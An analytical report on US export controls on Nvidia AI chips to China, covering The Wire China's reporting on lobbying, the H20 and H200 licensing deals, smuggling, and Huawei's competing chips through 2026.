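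The AI diffusion rule of January 2025 went further. Officials feared China was getting chips through third countries such as the United Arab Emirates. The rule divided the world into three groups, according to the Congressional Research Service. Eighteen partner countries needed no licence. Most others could buy chips for approved data centres, up to a cap on total computing power. China, Russia and North Korea faced a presumption of denial, meaning BIS would normally refuse a licence.

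Ned Finkle of Nvidia called the rule a "200+ page regulatory morass". Michael Horowitz, who had worked on it at the Pentagon, told The Wire China that having more American technology abroad makes it more likely that some will reach China, but that tight limits leave markets that Chinese companies could fill. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, wanted to stop chips being diverted to China without blocking legitimate sales elsewhere. In May 2025 he posted that the rule "must go", and five days later the Commerce Department announced that it had rescinded the rule.

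The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not formally repeal the diffusion rule until its November 2026 rule on remote use. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the new rule, states that BIS never enforced the old one. The new rule brings back part of the diffusion rule by limiting what Chinese companies can rent abroad, but it exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what people see on shopping sites and social media.

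### Two ways to lobby

The big American toolmakers and Nvidia both fought the controls, but the toolmakers pressed for narrow rules rather than none. They hired the firm of Bruce Mehlman, a well-known lobbyist, and sent many letters to Congress and the agencies. A former senior Commerce official told The Wire China that Nvidia "wanted no line to be drawn" and might have had more say over where the line went if it had taken another approach.

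Five people said that in private meetings, Nvidia's representatives dismissed supporters of the controls as dumb or uninformed. In March 2025, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, published a report on chip smuggling that criticised Nvidia. Within an hour, the company asked for a meeting. An NSC official told Chivvis and Hsia that Nvidia's lobbying was a "scorched-earth campaign". Most of these accounts come from people Nvidia was lobbying against. Nvidia told the magazine in a statement that its commercial sales threatened national security no more than uncontrolled products like airliners and pickup trucks do.

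The two accounts disagree about the toolmakers. According to the Carnegie Endowment study, the toolmakers generally supported the restrictions more because they sold less to China. This claim is hard to reconcile with their lobbying and continued sales there.

The controls did not do Nvidia the damage that its lobbyists had predicted. Its revenue from China almost tripled between 2022 and 2024, while China's share of its total revenue fell from 21 to 13 per cent, so the total must have grown nearly fivefold. In 2025 Nvidia lobbied more effectively when Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, took its case directly to Trump. In August Trump described the H20 as "obsolete", which two analysts told the magazine sounded like Nvidia's private talking points.

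### Lost specialists and controls for sale

Some officials told Berman and Chen that Trump's deals with chipmakers reflected the president's whim rather than a deliberate change of strategy, because the people who used to make the policy had gone. In April 2025 Trump fired David Feith, the NSC's senior director for technology, after meeting the far-right activist Laura Loomer, and the administration later closed the directorate that Chhabra had run. In July the State Department closed its office for emerging technology, saying that this had streamlined decisions. A former official compared the result to building "a nonproliferation regime with no physicists".

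BIS had lost at least 30 per cent of the staff who worked on export control policy and licences, through resignations and cuts by DOGE, Trump's cost-cutting office. The article names no source for that figure. Three people said that BIS had been sidelined and that its head, Jeffrey Kessler, had little access to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Tens of thousands of licence applications were waiting for a decision. The backlog also kept chips and tools from Chinese companies, so it did not simply favour China. BIS stood to receive 59 per cent more funding if Congress agreed.

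The episode over chip-design software is the best evidence that controls had become something to trade. China had suspended exports of rare earths and the magnets made from them. In May 2025 the administration retaliated by requiring licences for design software going to China, and in July it dropped the requirement after Beijing agreed to resume some rare earth sales. The Congressional Research Service confirms the order of events and the link with rare earths. The claim that BIS staff had no part in drafting the software controls comes from The Wire China's own reporting.

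Allen had counted design software among the most important chokepoints in 2022. If China's access to it was dangerous in May, it was still dangerous in July, because China's chip industry had not changed enough in between. Matt Axelrod, who ran export enforcement at BIS under Biden, pointed out the diplomatic harm. China had long claimed that the United States used export controls for economic leverage, and American officials had always denied it.

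Fortune (2025) had noticed the same change weeks earlier, writing that the deal giving the government 15 per cent of Nvidia's H20 revenue turned the controls into "something like a bargaining chip". The Congressional Research Service questioned the deal's legality, because the Constitution forbids export taxes and a statute bars BIS from charging for licences. Two months after the magazine's article came out, the government suspended the affiliates rule, a decision the law firm Miller & Chevalier also attributes to the trade negotiations. An anonymous Trump official told Berman and Chen that the H20 affair looked worse than it was, since the administration had put a licence requirement on a chip that Biden had left uncontrolled.

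### What the controls are for

Sullivan told The Wire China that frontier AI would bring military and intelligence advantages that America should never surrender, and that the controls "should not be up for negotiation". Liza Tobin, who worked on China at the NSC under both Trump and Biden, argued that selling the H20 helped China get through its present shortage while it worked toward the self-reliance it wants. Khan objected to Huang's next proposal, a weakened version of Nvidia's newest chip, arguing that Chinese companies could make up for the weakness by buying more chips, so unlimited sales would be "tantamount to canceling the chip control policy".

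Nvidia replied that the controls had enriched Huawei and cost the American public billions in tax revenue "without a single benefit in return". The last claim is an overstatement, but the point about Huawei resembles the Treasury's 2022 argument that cutting China off would push it to build its own industry. The usual answer is that China was going to do that anyway. In 2014 its government had already set a goal of leading every part of the chip supply chain by 2030. The dispute therefore depends largely on how quickly China can make good chips in quantity, and Trump's own advisers disagreed about that. In June 2025 Lutnick told lawmakers that China would make only about 200,000 advanced chips that year, far fewer than it needed. Weeks later Sacks attacked the Biden rules for assuming that China could not make enough to export.

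Dean Ball, a lead writer of Trump's AI Action Plan who had just left the administration, called the military rationale "a nice lie people in DC have told themselves". He argued that China's armed forces would get the computing they needed whether or not Nvidia sold the H20 there, and that the real aim was therefore economic competition.

The official text of 2022 justified the controls by citing military decision-making, weapons design and the surveillance of citizens. But the officials Chivvis and Hsia interviewed also spoke of economic advantage and of winning a race to artificial general intelligence, so Ball was right that the aims were broader than the official text. The breadth of the controls is weaker evidence for Ball's view. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its best processors to a Chinese military university, which kept getting them through shell companies.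 After failures like that, a government worried only about the military might have decided to cut off every Chinese buyer.

### Policy in 2026

The Wire China does not appear to have published a comparable investigation of the 2026 changes outside its paywall. It advertised a later story on the memory maker YMTC by saying that sanctions and export controls had "failed to contain" the company's rise.

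Later events partly support the 2025 article. The Next Web's *Chip export controls were not a major topic in Beijing* reports that Washington cleared sales of Nvidia's H200 to several Chinese firms shortly after Trump met Xi Jinping in May 2026. In the days before the summit, China attacked the MATCH Act, a bill in Congress that would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American controls on tools. The American trade representative said afterwards that chip controls had not been a major topic at the summit.

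The article's explanation fits the November rule on remote access less well. A former official had told Berman and Chen that the administration would do little on export controls until Trump had most of what he wanted on trade. Yet BIS tightened them the week Trump was due to visit China, as Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) noted, and American officials were preparing for Beijing to respond.

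The administration was also divided over how to regulate foreign sales of Nvidia's chips. Earlier in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent challenged Lutnick in the White House Situation Room, according to a CNN report cited in ChinaTechNews' *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). Congress may now add its own restrictions. The Information's *Nvidia's Next Headache* reports that White House officials sent congressional staff comments in late October on export control measures under consideration for an annual package of policy legislation.

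## What did it report on Nvidia's China chips and China's AI compute?

In late August 2022 the Commerce Department ordered Nvidia to stop selling its most important AI chip, the A100, to customers in China. Nvidia said the order put $400 million of that quarter's sales at risk, and its shares fell 6 per cent. In *The AI Lockout*, a cover story the following March, Chen (2023) looked at how both sides had fared since. Nvidia had quickly brought out a modified chip for China, the A800, and was reporting record sales, driven by fast-growing demand for AI. Chen concluded that the order was mainly hurting China.

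### Why Chinese developers depended on Nvidia

Chen's main argument is about software. Since 2006 Nvidia had spent more than $10 billion on CUDA, a platform that lets people program its GPUs in a standard language and includes libraries of ready-made code. Hans Mosesmann, a semiconductor analyst, told Chen that a company looking for a cancer drug could use these libraries instead of hiring 100 to 150 engineers to write its own algorithm. But code written for CUDA runs only on Nvidia's chips, so anyone who switches to another supplier has to rewrite it, even if the new chip is just as fast.

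Switching away from Nvidia gets harder as more people use CUDA. When a problem is too big for Princeton's own supercomputers, researchers there take it to a national centre in Texas. Their code has to run in both places, so the university and the centre both buy Nvidia chips.

China was in the same position. Nvidia had been offering CUDA courses with the Ministry of Education since 2011, and its customers included Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. Fubon Securities, a Taiwanese brokerage, estimated that 95 per cent of China's large data centres ran on Nvidia chips, though Chen does not explain how Fubon arrived at that figure. A study co-written by Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University also found that Chinese developers had trained most of their large language models on Nvidia chips. AMD, Nvidia's closest competitor, expected no material loss from the restrictions, presumably because it had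 little business in China to lose.

### Chips designed around the limits

The October 2022 rule covered a chip only if it reached both 4,800 units of what the rules now call total processing performance and an interconnect bandwidth of 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s). The A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a total processing performance of 4,992 (312 times 16). Its interconnect bandwidth is exactly 600 GB/s. Lennart Heim, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, told Chen that the limits were "exactly where the A100 sits".

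A chip therefore escaped the rule if either its speed or its interconnect bandwidth was below the limit. For the A800, Nvidia kept the A100's speed and cut the interconnect bandwidth by a third, to 400 GB/s. Chen pointed out that Nvidia could do the same with the H100. It then did so with the H800, which was more than three times as fast as the A100 that Washington had just banned.

The October 2023 rule dropped the interconnect test, so a chip with a total processing performance of 4,800 or more needed a licence however slowly it exchanged data with other chips. BIS also introduced performance density, which is total processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without this measure, a company could have divided a powerful design into several small chips, each below the performance limit. Data-centre chips below 4,800 now needed a licence if they had a performance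 of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a performance of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

Nvidia designed the H20 to fit just under these limits. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a rating of 2,368. Dividing that rating by the chip's area of about 814 square millimetres gives a density of 2.9.

| Chip | Total processing performance | Interconnect (GB/s) | Performance density | Sales to China |
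|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Licence required since August 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | Unrestricted until the October 2023 rule |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 19 | Unrestricted until the October 2023 rule |
| RTX 4090 (gaming) | about 5,300 | 64 | 8.7 | Unrestricted until the October 2023 rule |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | Unrestricted until April 2025 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | 19 | Case-by-case licences since January 2026 |

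The 2023 rule also made one of Chen's observations outdated. The article said that nothing stopped Nvidia from selling its RTX gaming chips in China, although they were nearly as powerful as the A100 and China's top nuclear weapons laboratory had used them. That was correct in March 2023, because gaming chips exchanged data too slowly to fall under the earlier rule. The 2023 rule could restrict a chip for its processing speed alone, which put the RTX 4090 over the limit, and Nvidia produced a slower version for Chinese gamers.

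The H20 calculates at only about 15 per cent of the H100's speed, but its faster memory partly made up for this when running language models. The chip has to read a model's parameters from memory again and again as the model generates an answer, so memory speed often matters more than calculation speed. In December 2024, BIS banned separate sales of this type of memory, called high-bandwidth memory, to China but left it legal inside an H20.

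### The H20 and the 15 per cent

When the Trump administration required a licence for the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for stock it could no longer sell. In August the administration agreed to let sales resume in return for 15 per cent of the proceeds, which The Wire China called a "gratuity-like" cut. The government had not yet put the arrangement into a regulation when the magazine published "Walling Off China" that September. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, had told investors in August that BIS had licensed some Chinese customers, so Nvidia could have shipped some chips without paying the government.

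According to the Congressional Research Service, Beijing then raised security concerns about the H20 and effectively blacklisted the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had designed for China. In September, China's market regulator announced that Nvidia had broken the terms of a 2020 antitrust review. One of those terms required Nvidia to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its GPUs, which would have helped them stockpile before new controls took effect.

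Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025. The deal had caused a constitutional argument, but the Treasury's 15 per cent share of those sales would be just about $7.5 million.

### The H200 and Beijing's refusal

On 8 December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200, an H100 with more and faster memory, to approved Chinese customers. The H200's rating is more than three times the 2023 limit and almost seven times that of the H20. It was a full-strength chip, though a generation older than the weakened one that Khan had warned against selling.

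BIS changed its licensing policy in January 2026. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, says Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The government's share rose to 25 per cent and became a tariff. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and Nvidia pays the tariff when it brings them into the United States on their way to China. The detour is probably meant to avoid the constitutional ban on export taxes, which doesn't cover imports.

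Sales were slow to start. In mid-July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said deliveries had begun in very limited numbers, according to Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026). ifeng's *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026) reports that the H200 made up less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue that quarter, which works out at under $890 million. ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips, although Washington would allow each buyer up to 100,000.

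In the following quarter, which ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H100's generation. These sales made up about 2 per cent of the $115.8 billion in revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter. China had accounted for 21 per cent of revenue in 2022. On 17 November Kress said that Nvidia was no longer shipping these chips to China. She did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent.

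By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) cites two people who told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because China would not approve large-scale imports. That figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. If the $2.4 billion had paid for all 600,000, each would have cost $4,000, well below even the $10,000 that Chen gave as the price of an A100. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of those chips as sales to China, or Reuters's sources overestimated the number. Even a much smaller stockpile would show that Chinese companies wanted more of these chips than their government would let in.

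### The argument over smuggling

Nvidia requested a meeting after Samuel Hammond's report on smuggling. Hammond told The Wire China that the company's representatives insisted at the meeting that there was no evidence of diversion, and said "you'd have to be totally uninformed" to believe them. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had also said publicly that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Berman and Chen wrote that there was growing evidence to the contrary.

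Much of the information on chip smuggling came from outside the magazine. CNAS estimated in June 2025 that smugglers had probably taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024. On the day Trump approved H200 sales to China, the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network accused of exporting or trying to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s.

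Huang has since given up the broad denial. In December 2026, after 11 hours of questions in Congress, he admitted that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China (Gioino, 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, Fortune). He said Nvidia hadn't known. A Republican senator has demanded letters from the Commerce Department that would show what officials had told the company.

The questions centred on Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips, and on Huang's undisclosed relationship with one of its former executives. Huang had resigned on 12 November, and the board reinstated him eleven days later. Stanciuc's *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’* (2026) reports that Huang maintains Megaspeed did not divert chips to China. According to Caixin, Singapore decided not to prosecute the former executive but barred her from the country, while American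 investigators said they were still looking into the company. Global Times' *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO with immediate effect* (2026) quotes a post in which Trump wrote that the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang.

Hammond was therefore right that smuggling was happening. How much Nvidia knew about it is still in dispute.

### How the 2023 forecasts turned out

Jack Dongarra, who has tracked the world's fastest supercomputers for decades, told Chen that the controls would slow China's AI development but not stop it. The best-known test of that forecast is DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models startled American investors in January 2025. It trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and wrote software to work around their slow interconnect. The H800 was legal when Nvidia sold it, so DeepSeek's success partly reflects the loophole that BIS left in the 2022 rule.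 The research group Epoch AI estimated at the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. That fits Dongarra's forecast, although nobody can say how far behind Chinese models would have been without the controls.

Chen also expected Chinese developers to face "ballooning costs and considerable delays". Curtis Hillegas, who buys Princeton's supercomputers, said electricity and cooling make up about two thirds of a system's cost over three years, so old chips end up costing more. Ding's study had found that some researchers used less efficient Chinese chips and cut their training runs short, possibly for lack of money.

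This forecast was right about hardware but underestimated how much software improvements would offset the expense. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research and experiments. Huawei instead matches Nvidia by using more chips and electricity. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascend AI chips, compared with 72 chips in Nvidia's rack from the same period. It delivers about 1.7 times the computing power but draws nearly four times as much electricity, so each calculation takes more than twice the energy.

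Chen was right about both the appeal and the weakness of renting computing power. The Financial Times had reported that iFlytek and SenseTime, two Chinese AI companies on the Entity List, were using A100s in other companies' data centres, which the rules allowed. Heim thought Washington should prefer this to selling chips because "you can cut off cloud computing access at any time". Washington first tried to do so more than three and a half years later, with its remote-access rule of November 2026. Chen had thought China's restrictions on sending data abroad might hinder such rentals, but enough companies evidently rented chips for Washington to act.

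Analysts also told Chen that China could easily need a decade to build a company that could rival TSMC as it was at the time. That decade ends in 2033, and SMIC's progress since then at the 7 nm level, without EUV, neither confirms nor refutes the forecast. Chen's statement that Huawei relied on TSMC to make its AI chips was already out of date, since after 2020 it could be true only if TSMC didn't know it was making chips for Huawei.

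### Too few chips, or a stronger Huawei?

Supporters of the controls can point to Huawei's own figures. The Ascend 910C, its leading AI chip of 2025, performs about 800 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a rating of 12,800, roughly four fifths of the H200's. Its successor, the Ascend 950, has a rating of only about 8,000 in the plans Huawei published in September 2025. Huawei did not expect to reach 16,000, about the H100's rating, until the Ascend 960 at the end of 2027, five years after Nvidia put the H100 into full production.

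Quantity is the bigger problem. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick estimated that all of China would make about 200,000 advanced chips in 2025. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. Even that many would provide less computing power than the H200s reported to be waiting in Hong Kong. Chinese developers have also complained about the shortage. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In November 2026 Caixin was still asking how Chinese AI laboratories could keep growing without enough computing power.

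China's share of the world's AI computing is small too, though hard to measure. In Epoch AI's database of large AI computing clusters, China had about 15 per cent of total performance in May 2025 and the United States had about 75 per cent. The database covers only a fraction of the world's clusters and sorts them by location, so a data centre in Malaysia counts as Malaysian even if all its customers are Chinese.

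Nvidia thinks the same events helped Huawei. After the 2022 order, it warned in its annual report that the restrictions might encourage Chinese customers to look for other suppliers. In October 2025 Huang said that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market had fallen from 95 per cent to zero. Before the controls, companies like Alibaba and Tencent had good reasons to stay with CUDA whatever their government wanted. Once they could no longer count on Nvidia's chips, rewriting their software for Huawei's began to make commercial sense. This is the best argument against the controls, because Chen had identified the slow growth of Chinese alternatives to CUDA as China's weakness.

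But it doesn't explain why Nvidia sold so little in 2026, when Washington was willing to license a chip far better than anything Huawei made and Beijing kept most of the supply out. Nvidia can reply that years of controls convinced Beijing not to depend on American suppliers. The controls probably did strengthen Beijing's resolve, but China's 2014 plan for its chip industry predates them. For now, the evidence that the controls are constraining China is stronger than the evidence that they have backfired, since Huawei still cannot make enough chips to replace the ones China is refusing.

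Beijing's requests also suggest that its difficulty is with high-bandwidth memory, which Huawei needs for its Ascend chips. In 2025, Beijing was reportedly pressing Washington to relax the controls on this memory while it was discouraging purchases of the H20.
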